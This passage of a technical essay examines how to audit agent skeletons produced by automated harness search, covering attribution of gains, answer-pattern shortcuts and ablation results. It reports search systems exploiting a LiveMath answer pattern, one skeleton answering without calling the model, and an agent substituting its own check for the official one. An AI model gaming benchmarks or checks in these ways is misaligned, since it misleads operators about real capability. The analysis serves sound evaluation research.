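$G$ also includes luck, because the method calculates all these scores on the search set. The method first checks that the difference between $S_0$ and $S_{\mathrm{best}}$ is statistically significant, but that check doesn't account for $S_{\mathrm{best}}$ having been picked from many candidates. On SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, two winning skeletons had no detected shortcuts and no gain from scaling, so the method assigned 100% of their gains to the residual. Those gains were 8.3 and 12.5 points on the search set, or only four and six tasks out of 48, and both skeletons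 did worse than the starting skeleton on held-out tasks.

Either bound can also fail. A clumsy edit that breaks useful code along with the shortcut makes $O$ too large. Scoring the scaled baseline too generously makes $T$ too large and $G$ too small. For example, an auditor might count a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds, even though the operator could not tell which attempt succeeded.

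### Results from 25 settings

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of executor model, benchmark and search system. The search systems were Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness; SkillOpt, which edits only a written guide for the executor model; and AHE, which edits prompts, tools and memory. Twenty-one combinations showed a significant gain on the search set. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 combinations.

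The shares differ greatly between benchmarks, which the overall averages don't show. The table gives the mean shares for the 21 results, grouped by benchmark. The CREATE benchmark requires many varied, good answers to open questions.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting (O) | Test-time scaling (T) | Residual (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household game) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
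| CREATE (creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

With more SWE-bench runs and fewer on ALFWorld, the overall figure for overfitting could easily have been 20% instead of 54%. The figure applies only to this mix of benchmarks and can't serve as an estimate for another searched skeleton. An operator whose tasks resemble software repair has much less reason to worry about shortcuts than one with a fixed set of similar questions, but the auditor still has to make the comparison for each system.

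A gain from test-time scaling is legitimate and may well persist on new tasks, but it means the operator is paying at least partly for extra computation rather than a better design. On CREATE, one winning agent made 20 calls per question, and the starting skeleton achieved about half of that agent's gain when given equal computing power. With another executor model, the scaled starting skeleton beat the winning agent, so the operator could have had a better result without running a search.

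### The answer pattern in LiveMath

LiveMath has multiple-choice questions about research-level mathematics. Some include an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 questions in the search set, and it was the right answer all 21 times. A program that chose it whenever it appeared would score at least 60% on that set without doing any mathematics.

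The option is never wrong in these questions, and all three search systems found this pattern. The Meta-Harness winner for the smallest Qwen model looks for two phrases from the option and, if it finds either, returns the option without calling the model. SkillOpt's guide makes the option the default choice and lets the model reject it only under strict conditions. AHE added an instruction to the prompt to treat the option as a serious candidate and choose it if a stronger true statement exists. Someone reading only the SkillOpt and AHE text might approve of it as sensible advice on mathematical caution, because the evidence against it is in the questions.

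The held-out questions came from the same source and had the same flaw, so testing on them did not expose the shortcut. The option appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was again always correct. The Meta-Harness winner for the smallest model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall score was about 60%, nearly double its score on the questions where it had to use the model.

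Held-out tasks guard against a skeleton that scores well because it memorised individual questions or got them right by chance. A skeleton can still pass them by exploiting a pattern that runs through the whole benchmark, which is how the ALFWorld controller passed its held-out test without calling a model.

An auditor who suspects a pattern can split the held-out score by whether the pattern is present, which takes a few minutes and needs no new runs. The insurer could compare claims whose numbers end in F with all the others. The auditor can also change the pattern and keep the task, for example by rewriting some LiveMath questions so that the suspicious option is false. *Bad Genius* (2026) builds on this idea by altering benchmark tasks and checking whether a gain from the search survives on the new versions. It proposes that benchmark maintainers publish a fixed archive of such versions,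 so that anyone can score an old or new system on them. The alterations still have to be fair. If removing the F from a claim number also removed a fact that staff legitimately used, a lower score would not show that the gain had come from the pattern.

### What validation repaired

A common safeguard is to choose the winner by its score on a third set of tasks, the *validation set*, instead of the search set. Ding and colleagues added this to Meta-Harness in 16 settings. The meta agent could see each candidate's total validation score but not the validation tasks or the records of those runs. The researchers then used held-out tasks to test both the skeleton that scored best on the search set and the one that scored best on the validation set.

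On average, choosing by validation raised the held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on ALFWorld, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath. It lowered the score slightly on CREATE. The held-out result improved in 10 settings and got worse in 6. The gain on LiveMath was small because the validation questions contained the same answer pattern and would have rewarded the same shortcut.

Choosing a skeleton by its validation score also introduces selection error. LiveMath had 18 validation questions and SWE-bench had 24, so a skeleton could easily win by luck. An operator who chooses this way should still test the winner on tasks that played no part in the choice, and report that score.

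### Equal budgets

A search is expensive, and an operator could instead spend the money on more attempts with its current skeleton. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these choices in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents do through a command line. They gave each method a budget of five rounds or attempts and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. For the searches they used AHE, without the part that looks for existing skeletons elsewhere.

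| Method | Solved, no tests available | Solved within five attempts, tests available |
|---|---|---|
| Starting skeleton, one attempt | 68.2% | not applicable |
| Independent attempts with the starting skeleton | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of one solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Search for one skeleton for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A redesigned skeleton for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the agent had to judge its own work, and the search made the skeleton slightly worse, with GPT-5.4's score falling from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, the search did better than a single attempt but worse than the simpler ways of using the budget. Some of these differences amount to only two or three tasks, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that the search had no clear advantage.

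A search costs money once, while making five attempts instead of one costs five times as much on every future task. A search might therefore repay its cost if it found a skeleton that solved more tasks at the first attempt. Wang and colleagues tested this by searching on 45 tasks, choosing a winner on 10 others and trying it on the remaining 34. The starting skeleton and the winner both solved 63.2% on average. With only 34 tasks, that result can't rule out a gain of a few points, but it gives an operator no reason to expect one.

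Search results also vary from one run to the next. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 ways of searching for solutions to mathematical problems, giving each the same number of model outputs. They ran each version five times on each of 12 combinations of model and problem. They also ran a baseline, a simple procedure that always tries to improve the best solution so far, 30 or 100 times per combination. No version was reliably better across the 12, and elaborate versions often did worse than simpler ones. They note that earlier comparisons commonly relied on three runs. An operator who has run one search can report on the skeleton it produced, but has little evidence that the same search would do well again.

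### Gains that survived the checks

Some searches do find better designs, and the clearest cases in Ding and colleagues' results are in software repair. For one small Qwen model, the search added a warning when a command has failed to change any file, so that the model doesn't submit a repair it never made. This warning would help with almost any programming task. The same skeleton warns the model when a repair adds 12 or more lines or deletes 8 or more, because successful repairs in the search set tended to be short. That rule could discourage a correct long repair elsewhere, and disabling it removed 23% of the gain. After subtracting another 23% for extra computing power, 54% of the gain remained, and the skeleton also improved results on held-out tasks.

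An operator can make such results more likely by restricting the search. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rejected any edit that mentioned a specific task, test or private name from the code under repair. After a search on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the full method raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 450 unseen tasks from 51.6% to 60.4%, while AHE reached 54.7%. A gain of nearly nine points on 450 tasks is too large to attribute to luck. But the baselines don't include the starting skeleton with equal computing power, so some of the gain could still come from test-time scaling. In an intermediate version, when the researchers added the agent's own complaints about its skeleton to the meta agent's evidence, the score on the 50 search tasks rose from 62% to 66%, but the score on unseen tasks fell from 58.4% to 55.8%.

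Tian and colleagues found held-out gains on DeepPlanning, a travel-planning benchmark with scores from 0 to 1. The search raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.16 to 0.30 and a 9-billion-parameter one from 0.32 to 0.44. They also separated these gains by what had improved. An agent that delivers no plan scores zero, so the overall score is the share of tasks with a plan, $r$, times the average quality of those plans, $q$. A change in the score then splits exactly:

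$$\Delta(rq) = q\,\Delta r + r'\,\Delta q$$

where $r'$ is the new share. During the search, the smaller model delivered plans for 88% of tasks instead of 59%, and this accounted for 0.077 of a gain of 0.136. The average plan also seemed to be better. But on tasks where the model had delivered a plan both with and without the evolved skeleton, quality rose by only 0.01 to 0.02. The search had mostly stopped the model from getting stuck, which is worth having, but an operator who advertised better planning would be wrong. The same split would help with the insurer's skeleton if it sends some claims to staff, since a higher score could come from deciding more claims or from deciding them better.

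The largest gains with equal budgets come from games. After disappointing results on Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, and allowed 2,000 actions per game. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. Agents that could rewrite their memory, tools and instructions during play scored about 80% higher than those with a fixed skeleton (77.5 against 43.3 with Claude Opus 4.8, and 38.2 against 21.1 with GPT-5.6 Terra). In five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gains were 13% and 8.5%.

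The same number of game actions can involve different numbers of model calls, so the budgets may match less closely than they seem to. Still, some improvements have a clear mechanism. The agents wrote tools that compare successive images or record which situations lead to which others, and in one game GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench, depend more on suitable tools and give more detailed feedback.

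These agents adapted their skeletons to each game separately, so the result doesn't show that a search can find one skeleton that works for every game. An auditor's finding about the skeleton from one game may also not apply to the next, because the agent will have rewritten the code in between.

### Deciding what counts as a shortcut

The percentages from Harness-Delta Attribution look exact, but they depend on several decisions. Ding and colleagues give an AI agent written instructions with definitions and examples, and the agent chooses how to measure computing power, looks for shortcuts and proposes edits to disable them. A person reviews the choice of computing budget and the list of shortcuts. Ding and colleagues do not report how often the agent misses a shortcut or disables something useful. An operator could find out by planting known shortcuts in clean skeletons, as other researchers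 have done with edits that break a skeleton's scoring.

Even matching the computing budget involves a choice. AHE's winner on CREATE made an average of 2.46 calls per question, while the starting skeleton made 1.04. Each question takes a whole number of calls, so the comparison gave the starting skeleton three, about a fifth more than the winner's average. Scaling explained 75% of the gain on that basis, and would probably have explained less with two calls.

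Deciding what counts as a shortcut is harder. Ding and colleagues count a mechanism as overfitting if it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark or search set, so that its benefit may disappear on new tasks with the same objective. The LiveMath option clearly qualifies, but the ALFWorld case is less clear because the rule that a fridge cools things is true in any kitchen. Whether that rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the skeleton is for, as does the verdict on the controller as a whole.

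The insurer's auditor will meet the same difficulty. Refusing claims because their numbers end in F is clearly a shortcut, while treating a burst pipe as sudden damage is knowledge of the policy. A harder case might be a rule that sends every claim above £5,000 for stricter review because staff refused large claims more often. The rule will keep raising the score as long as staff keep their habits, so it isn't a quirk of the old claims. Whether it belongs in $O$ or $G$ depends on whether the skeleton is meant to predict staff decisions or to apply the policy, and the insurer should have settled that before the search. If it didn't, the auditor can calculate the split both ways and publish the list of disabled lines with each result, so that anyone who disagrees about a line can put it back and rerun the comparison.

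## Recovering reasons for each part

Even after the insurer's auditor has worked out how much of the 20-point gain is real, the claimant with the burst pipe still wants to know why the skeleton keeps the shorter answer when its reviewers disagree. Nobody at the insurer ever had a reason for this rule, but the search archive can show how it got there. The text that the meta agent generated with the code may offer a reason for the rule, and new runs with and without it can show what it does now. An auditor who confuses these kinds of evidence can easily present a guess as the history of the design.

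### Tracing a part through the archive

Old versions of the code explain some parts very well. Hu and colleagues print a skeleton from their search called "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent", in which four calls with different expert roles each answer a science question. Three critics then comment on each answer. The critics must also set a field named `correct` to "True" if they are absolutely sure the answer is right. The skeleton passes on the comments but never reads the `correct` field, and it makes all 21 model calls even if every critic approves every answer.

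The request for a verdict makes sense in Self-Refine, a hand-designed agent that was one of the seeds. Its single critic has almost the same instruction, and its loop stops as soon as the critic returns "True". The searched skeleton includes the request but not the code that acted on the verdict. An auditor can therefore say with some confidence that the request came from Self-Refine, where it was meant to save calls. The expert roles probably came from another seed, LLM-Debate, which had a "Physics Expert" and a "Chemistry Expert".

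Similar wording doesn't show exactly where the sentence came from, because the meta agent reads the whole archive in every round and could have copied it from the seed or from a later skeleton that already contained it. In searches that build each version by editing one earlier version, the loop can store a *parent link* to that earlier version. The auditor can then find the round in which a part first appeared and compare the code before and after. This comparison, or *diff*, also shows what else changed in that round.

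Suppose the insurer's archive shows that the length rule first appeared in round 14, in an edit that also rewrote both reviewers' prompts, and that the score rose from 71% to 78%. The auditor can't tell from the score alone which change helped. If a rejected candidate with the same parent used the new prompts but settled disagreements at random, and it scored 77%, the prompts probably produced most of the gain. Few archives will contain such a candidate, but the auditor can write one and run it.

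The released runs of Meta Agent Search lack this information, so Wang and colleagues could not trace integrity findings through them as they did for the hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. An auditor can still read the winning skeleton, but can't tell whether a part survived many generations or first appeared in the winner. The auditor therefore can't claim that anything a part does is a selected effect, because a selected effect requires earlier copies of the part.

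A single parent link wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a new skeleton in this search can combine ideas from several earlier ones. Hu and colleagues reconstructed the history of their best ARC skeleton by finding similar ideas in earlier rounds. Such similarities make borrowing likely but don't prove it.

Auditors should also work from the stored code rather than a published copy. The ARC skeleton as printed would crash near the end because it passes a temperature setting to a function that doesn't accept one. Hu and colleagues renamed some variables for the appendix, which probably introduced the error.

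### Parts without effect

The unused verdict survived even though the meta agent's first review of its own code includes an instruction to look for redundant code and unnecessary steps. As with the idle safety reviewer, the score didn't penalize it. Researchers who evolve programs by random mutation and recombination have long seen such code, which they call *introns*, after the stretches of a gene that don't code for protein. Some parts of a searched skeleton may be there only because the meta agent copied them and nothing removed them.

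Unused code is harder to identify when a language model is involved, because asking for something can change the rest of the reply. In the peer-review skeleton, the requested format puts the verdict after the comments, so writing the verdict probably can't affect the comments, although the sentence asking for it could. The "Verified Multimodal Agent", another of Hu and colleagues' examples, asks a verifier for feedback and then for a corrected description of the problem. The agent uses the description and discards the feedback. But writing the feedback first may well help the model correct the description, so the discarded text could be useful.

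An auditor can prove from the code that nothing reads a field. To find out whether requesting the field matters, the auditor has to remove the request and run the skeleton again, preferably on several hundred tasks. If the score hardly changes, the auditor can say that any effect is small, but not that it is zero.

I know of no count of how much code in searched skeletons has no effect. The examples from Hu and colleagues show only that a well-known search produces some code of this kind. Wang and colleagues' evidence about edits that persist for 80 rounds doesn't help here, because an edit that persists can have a large effect.

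### Names and comments from the meta agent

The names a meta agent gives to agents and their parts are short explanations, and they can mislead. The "Verified Multimodal Agent", another skeleton from the mathematics search, does not handle images, despite its name. Its "Visual Representation Module" sends a text prompt to GPT-3.5 and receives text back. At best, the module's name refers to a verbal description of a picture. Hu and colleagues renamed one of their ARC agents "Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent" because they found the generated name confusing, and they marked the change in their table. An auditor needs to know which names came from the meta agent and which from a person.

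The longer description in the archive may fit an earlier version of the program better than the one that received the score. The meta agent may revise the description during its first review, but in the second review and in every crash repair, its instructions are to correct the code and repeat the earlier description. It puts its reasoning about a repair in a separate field, `debug_thought`. The auditor should ask for every intermediate version and the debugging notes, or at least check the description against the final code line by line.

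Comments inside the code can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. The best ARC skeleton combines all the feedback on a draft and then runs this line before asking for a revision:

```python
structured_feedback = ' '.join(set(combined_feedback.split())) # Avoid redundancy
```

The line splits the feedback into words, keeps one copy of each and joins them in an arbitrary order. "Rotate the grid, then swap the colours" might come out as "swap colours then the grid, Rotate". The comment is true, since the line does remove repeated words, but the line also destroys the sentences.

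Hu and colleagues noticed that the best agent for GPT-3.5 had a complex feedback mechanism, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. They suggested afterwards that GPT-3.5 needs the complex mechanism because it is worse at evaluating and refining answers. But in this skeleton, the model that revises the programs receives the feedback as scrambled words. The scrambled words may still help, but the gain could just as well come from drafting five programs, revising each three times and keeping those that solve the most worked examples. Someone could test this by replacing the line that scrambles the feedback with one that leaves the sentences intact, and again with one that deletes the feedback.

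The code of the "Divide and Conquer Agent" also differs from its description. According to a comment, the agent assigns each sub-problem to a specialised expert. In the code, the first sub-problem goes to the physics expert, the second to the chemistry expert and so on, whatever their subjects.

### Edits with forecasts

A meta agent's explanation is more useful if it can turn out to be wrong. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, required a forecast with every edit. Their system, AHE, began with a skeleton that had only a tool for running shell commands. The meta agent could change prompts, tools, memory, and *middleware*, which is code that runs between the model's steps and can add warnings or block actions. It could not change the scoring or the model's settings. Each round went as follows:

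1. The loop ran the current skeleton twice on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.
2. It compared the results with the forecasts from the previous round and reversed edits that had not worked.
3. A separate debugging agent read the run records and reported why each task had failed or succeeded.
4. The meta agent edited the skeleton, saved each change separately in a version history, and wrote an entry for it in a file called the *change manifest*.

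Each manifest entry records the failure that the edit addresses, the change and the reason for it, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. It also has a field for why the meta agent chose this kind of component over the alternatives, such as a tool instead of a prompt. The entry comes close to a design rationale, and the meta agent writes it before anyone knows the result.

After ten rounds, the score had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, or from 124 to 137 successes in 178 attempts (two at each of 89 tasks). Lin and colleagues picked the best round and reported its score on the same tasks that guided the search, so some of the gain may be luck. A later comparison with equal budgets found no clear advantage for a search of this kind. The finished skeleton also scored 2.3 to 10.1 points higher than the original with five other models or reasoning settings, but again on the same tasks.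 On 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks, while the number of tokens fell by 12%. The edits clearly work with more than one model, but there is much less evidence that they improve success on a different kind of task.

The next table shows how well the forecasts did over nine rounds. *Precision* is the share of forecast changes that happened, and *recall* is the share of changes that the meta agent had forecast.

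| Forecast | Precision | Random precision | Recall | Random recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that an edit would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks that an edit would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the meta agent targets real failures but mostly fails to predict the damage its edits cause. The second conclusion is well supported. The meta agent warned of 43 regressions, but only five of them occurred, along with 40 others it hadn't warned of. On average, 43 random warnings would have been right two or three times, and they would have been right five or more times about 10% of the time, so the meta agent's warnings may be no better than guesses.

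The first conclusion needs a stronger baseline. The random forecasts draw on all 89 tasks, but a task that already succeeds every time can't be fixed, and the meta agent knew which tasks had failed. Judging from the random figures, about six tasks improved per round and the meta agent named about nine. If 30 tasks had at least one failure in a typical round, picking nine of those at random would give a precision of about 19% and a recall of about 31%. The meta agent would still do better, but by less than a factor of two instead of five.

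Some forecasts would also come true without the edit. An agent that solves a task half the time will fail both attempts in one round out of four. In the next round, it has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once even if nothing has changed. An operator can measure this effect by rerunning the old skeleton alongside the new one and counting how many of the forecast fixes appear in both.

### What a correct forecast proves

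Lin and colleagues describe several edits in enough detail to compare the stated reasons with what happened. The `path-tracing` task requires the agent to render an image. In round 4, the agent rendered it correctly in both attempts but then deleted the file while tidying up. The meta agent added a guard to the shell tool that blocks the deletion of finished work, and predicted that the task would succeed. The agent succeeded twice in the next round. According to the records, it tried to delete the image again and the guard stopped it.

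This is good evidence for the stated reason, and most of it comes from the run records, which show the guard preventing the failure that its manifest entry describes. The records also help distinguish the guard's effect from that of a second edit in the same round, a prompt rule against cleaning up after a successful check. Both entries had forecast the same four tasks, so the loop's comparison of forecasts with results gave the two edits equal credit for this task. But the agent tried to delete the file despite the rule, and the guard stopped it.

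A forecast can also be right when the stated cause is wrong. In `mcmc-sampling-stan`, the agent has to fit a statistical model by random sampling and report two averages. It failed both attempts in each of the first five rounds, then succeeded in both attempts in each of the five rounds from round 6 on. Ten failures followed by ten successes can hardly be luck, and the manifest entry for one of the two new edits contained a forecast of this fix. That edit extended the guard to scripts that had passed a final check. The entry gives the cause of the failures as the agent rerunning or rewriting a script after getting it to converge. In the failing run that Lin and colleagues describe, however, the sampling never converged. The agent calculated the averages by another method, saved those, and stopped the real program after about three minutes.

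The second edit in that round fits this failure much better, because it warns the agent when the agent replaces the official check with its own. An operator who relied on the successful forecast would keep the right pair of edits, but would give a poor explanation of why they were there to the claimant or to an engineer who wanted to remove one.

Some improvements were not forecast. `db-wal-recovery`, a task about recovering a damaged database, went from one success in two attempts to two in two, and stayed at that level for the rest of the search. The improvement followed a 68-line addition to the prompt, whose manifest entry listed 14 tasks but not this one. Lin and colleagues explain the improvement by matching four of the eight new rules to mistakes in the failed attempt. The match is plausible, but they made it after seeing the result, so it is no stronger as evidence than any other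 rationale written afterwards.

None of this does much to test the field about alternatives. A correct forecast supports the claim that an edit helped certain tasks, but not that a different edit would have helped less, which is the claim that matters when someone challenges the choice of a rule. The loop also rarely identifies in advance what an edit will break, so even a manifest entry that predicted every fix correctly covers only the edit's benefits.

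### Testing one part at a time

An ablation doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. Lin and colleagues took four parts of the finished AHE skeleton and added each one separately to the original. The percentages in the table are theirs, and the last three columns convert their results for each level of difficulty into successful attempts gained or lost.

| Skeleton | Score | Change in points | Easy (8 attempts) | Medium (110) | Hard (60) |
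|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | | | | |
| With new memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 | −3 | +6 | +7 |
| With new tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 | −1 | +10 | −3 |
| With new middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 | +1 | +4 | −1 |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Sum of the four changes | | +8.8 | −4 | +20 | 0 |
| Finished skeleton | 77.0% | +7.3 | +1 | +11 | +1 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts interact, since the three gains add up to 11.1 points but the finished skeleton gained only 7.3. But that sum leaves out the prompt, which lowered the score. Including its loss brings the sum to 8.8 points, only three attempts more than the actual gain. The medium tasks are better evidence of interaction, because the separate changes there add up to 20 attempts while the finished skeleton gained 11. If two parts can each rescue the same failed attempt, the sum counts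 that attempt twice, although it can succeed only once.

With two parts $A$ and $B$ and an original skeleton $0$, the interaction is

$$I = \mathrm{score}(AB) - \mathrm{score}(A) - \mathrm{score}(B) + \mathrm{score}(0)$$

Suppose the insurer adds two checks that catch the same mistake. Either check alone raises the score by 5 points, and both together also raise it by 5, so $I$ is −5. An auditor who adds each check separately to the original skeleton will credit each with 5 points, for a total of 10. An auditor who removes each check separately from the finished skeleton will find that neither contributes anything, and might recommend deleting both. Both auditors did their experiments correctly, but neither total matches the actual gain of 5 points.

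A part-by-part account fails in such a case because each part's effect depends on which others are present. The auditor can still report a part's effect in a stated setting, and should test it both ways. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. The parts' values always add up to the total gain. The method requires testing 16 combinations for four parts and more than a billion for 30, and it only divides up the score, without showing what any part is for.

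On the hard tasks, the agent succeeded in 38 of 60 attempts with the new memory alone, but in only 32 with the finished skeleton. Interaction between the parts could explain the drop. Lin and colleagues say that the memory, middleware and prompt all make the agent check its work before finishing, so it wastes steps on repeated checks in long tasks. This is a sensible hypothesis, and an auditor could test it by counting those checks in the run records.

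Chance could plausibly explain many of these results instead. If 30 of the 89 tasks succeeded half the time and the rest always had the same result, two runs of an identical skeleton would typically differ by about five attempts. The measured changes for the middleware and the prompt are both four attempts. The prompt may therefore not be harmful, though the auditor should still be cautious about its manifest entries given this result. Most of the prompt probably comes from a 68-line addition in the first round of edits, after which the score reached a new high. That gain might have come from another edit in the same round, which let the agent set its own time limit for each command.

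Ablation also measures only the parts into which someone has divided the skeleton. The "tools" part of AHE is a 1,364-line program that contains the guard, the time limit and much else. Knowing that the whole program added 3.3 points doesn't explain any single rule in it. To test the insurer's length rule, the auditor would have to replace just the two lines that contain it, and measuring the effect could take thousands of claims because the reviewers seldom disagree.

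### Asking a model why the code is there

An auditor with no usable records might give the skeleton to a language model and ask for the purpose of each part. Bureš, Plášil and colleagues (2026), in *Component-based Development for the Era of AI Coding Agents*, warn against relying on this even in hand-built software. They say that coding agents working on existing programs have to reconstruct design intent from code that wasn't written to explain it. In their view, this leads to problems such as fragile changes, hidden dependencies and repeated rediscovery of decisions that someone should have written down. The position paper doesn't measure how often a model recovers the right intent.

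In an example from Bureš and colleagues, one component of a program for a small electronic device gives another the address of some data. The second component may copy the data at once or keep using the address for hours, and a programmer who guesses wrong can cause a crash much later. The code that hands over the address can look the same in both cases. They therefore write a specification for each component first and generate the code from it. They have tried this on one application with four components, and they call the evidence preliminary.

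With hand-built software, an auditor can sometimes check a model's reconstruction by asking the programmer. A searched skeleton often has no original intent to recover, but a model can still produce a fluent answer. For example, a model might explain the unused `correct` field as a way for the skeleton to stop early, which was its purpose in the seed but not in the code being audited. An auditor can therefore test a model by asking about parts already known to have no effect. If the model gives purposes for several of them, its explanations of the other parts deserve little trust.

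A reconstruction can still give the auditor a hypothesis about the length rule to test on old disagreements, like any other reason written afterwards. If the test supports it, the auditor should report it as an effect of the rule, with the date of the test, and not as the reason the rule is there.

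## Weighing test results against design reasons

The insurer could tell the claimant that it doesn't need a reason for the length rule, because the skeleton as a whole has passed its tests. This is a reasonable answer, since she wants a correct decision, and a long record of correct decisions may be better evidence that she will get one than an engineer's memo. But the record covers only old claims, and the insurer will use the skeleton on new ones. Test results and design reasons both support predictions about how it will handle new claims, and both can be wrong.

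### What a perfect score rules out

Imagine a skeleton that solves all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 at its first attempt, and suppose for now that someone drew those tasks at random from all the work it will ever do. If it fails on a share $p$ of that work and the results are independent, the chance of passing $n$ tasks in a row is

$$P(\text{no failures in } n \text{ tasks}) = (1-p)^n$$

A skeleton that fails on one task in 100 would pass all 89 about 41% of the time, so a perfect score can't rule out that failure rate. To find the rates it does rule out, statisticians usually look for the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

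$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 89 passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3.3%, or about one failure in 30 tasks. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would end without a failure. An insurer that wants to rule out an error rate above one wrong decision in 10,000 with the same confidence needs about 30,000 passes.

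One failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the insurer would then need about 47,000 claims. If it repairs the fault, it has to restart the count, because the earlier passes belong to a different program. For the same reason, a skeleton from round 40 of a search can't be credited with its ancestors' passes. Its own passes on the search set don't count either, because the loop selected it for those passes.

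### Two papers from 1993

Some software has to meet much stricter limits. An airliner's flight controls, for example, may need a chance of failure below one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing faults along the way doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six bugs in one experimental program and estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

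They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates, because if joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

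Skeletons that take a vote depend on the same assumption. Suppose each of three reviewers gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. At rates this high, a few hundred test questions would show which figure is closer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For someone with no prior opinion of a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, they give the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ as

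$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running without an error for as long again as it already has. If the insurer's skeleton has decided 30,000 claims in a row correctly and will handle 100,000 next year, it has only a 23% chance of deciding all of next year's claims correctly.

The formula assumes an observer who knows nothing else, but an insurer might reply that its search method has a good record. Littlewood and Strigini consider this argument too. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ previous uses, and the observer started without an opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five good skeletons from the same search method, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance of being good. Even that figure assumes the sixth project resembles the other five, and nobody has a convincing measure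 of similarity between software projects.

They also explain that testing and repairing a program brings diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A search loop probably also removes common failures first, because fixing them raises an average score more than fixing rare ones.

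How much reliability anyone can show varies with the system and with the evidence people can collect about it. The 1993 papers do not set one limit for all software. In their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who credited them with a fixed figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Testing claims overnight

The insurer is in a much better position than an aircraft maker. Butler and Finelli point out that testers can establish very high reliability for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of the million years. Household claims arrive over months, but the insurer could replay 30,000 old ones in little more than four hours if each took ten seconds and 20 ran at once.

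The insurer would still need 30,000 correct answers to compare with the skeleton's decisions. In their follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini say of simulation in general that once computing time no longer limits the number of tests, more of the doubt concerns the equipment that runs the tests and the *oracle*, the source that determines whether an answer is right. If the insurer's staff decided one old claim in 200 wrongly, the 30,000 answers would contain about 150 errors. A perfect skeleton would then seem to fail about 150 times, and one that repeated every staff mistake would get a perfect score.

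### Claims unlike the old ones

The $3/n$ rule also assumes that future cases come from the same mixture as the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody can yet calculate it for one environment from measurements made in another.

A small change in the mixture can matter a great deal. Suppose the insurer begins to cover home batteries, and they soon account for 1% of claims. The 30,000 old claims include none of these, so the skeleton might get all of them wrong. If $w$ is the share of the new kind, the limit on the overall failure rate becomes

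$$p_{\text{future}} \le (1-w)\,\frac{3}{n} + w$$

With $w$ at 1%, this comes to about 1.01%, or roughly 100 times the old limit. Running the skeleton on another 30,000 old claims would hardly change the figure, but running it on 300 battery claims would help a lot. Held-out tasks from the same source as the search set have the same gap, so they can also miss a shortcut.

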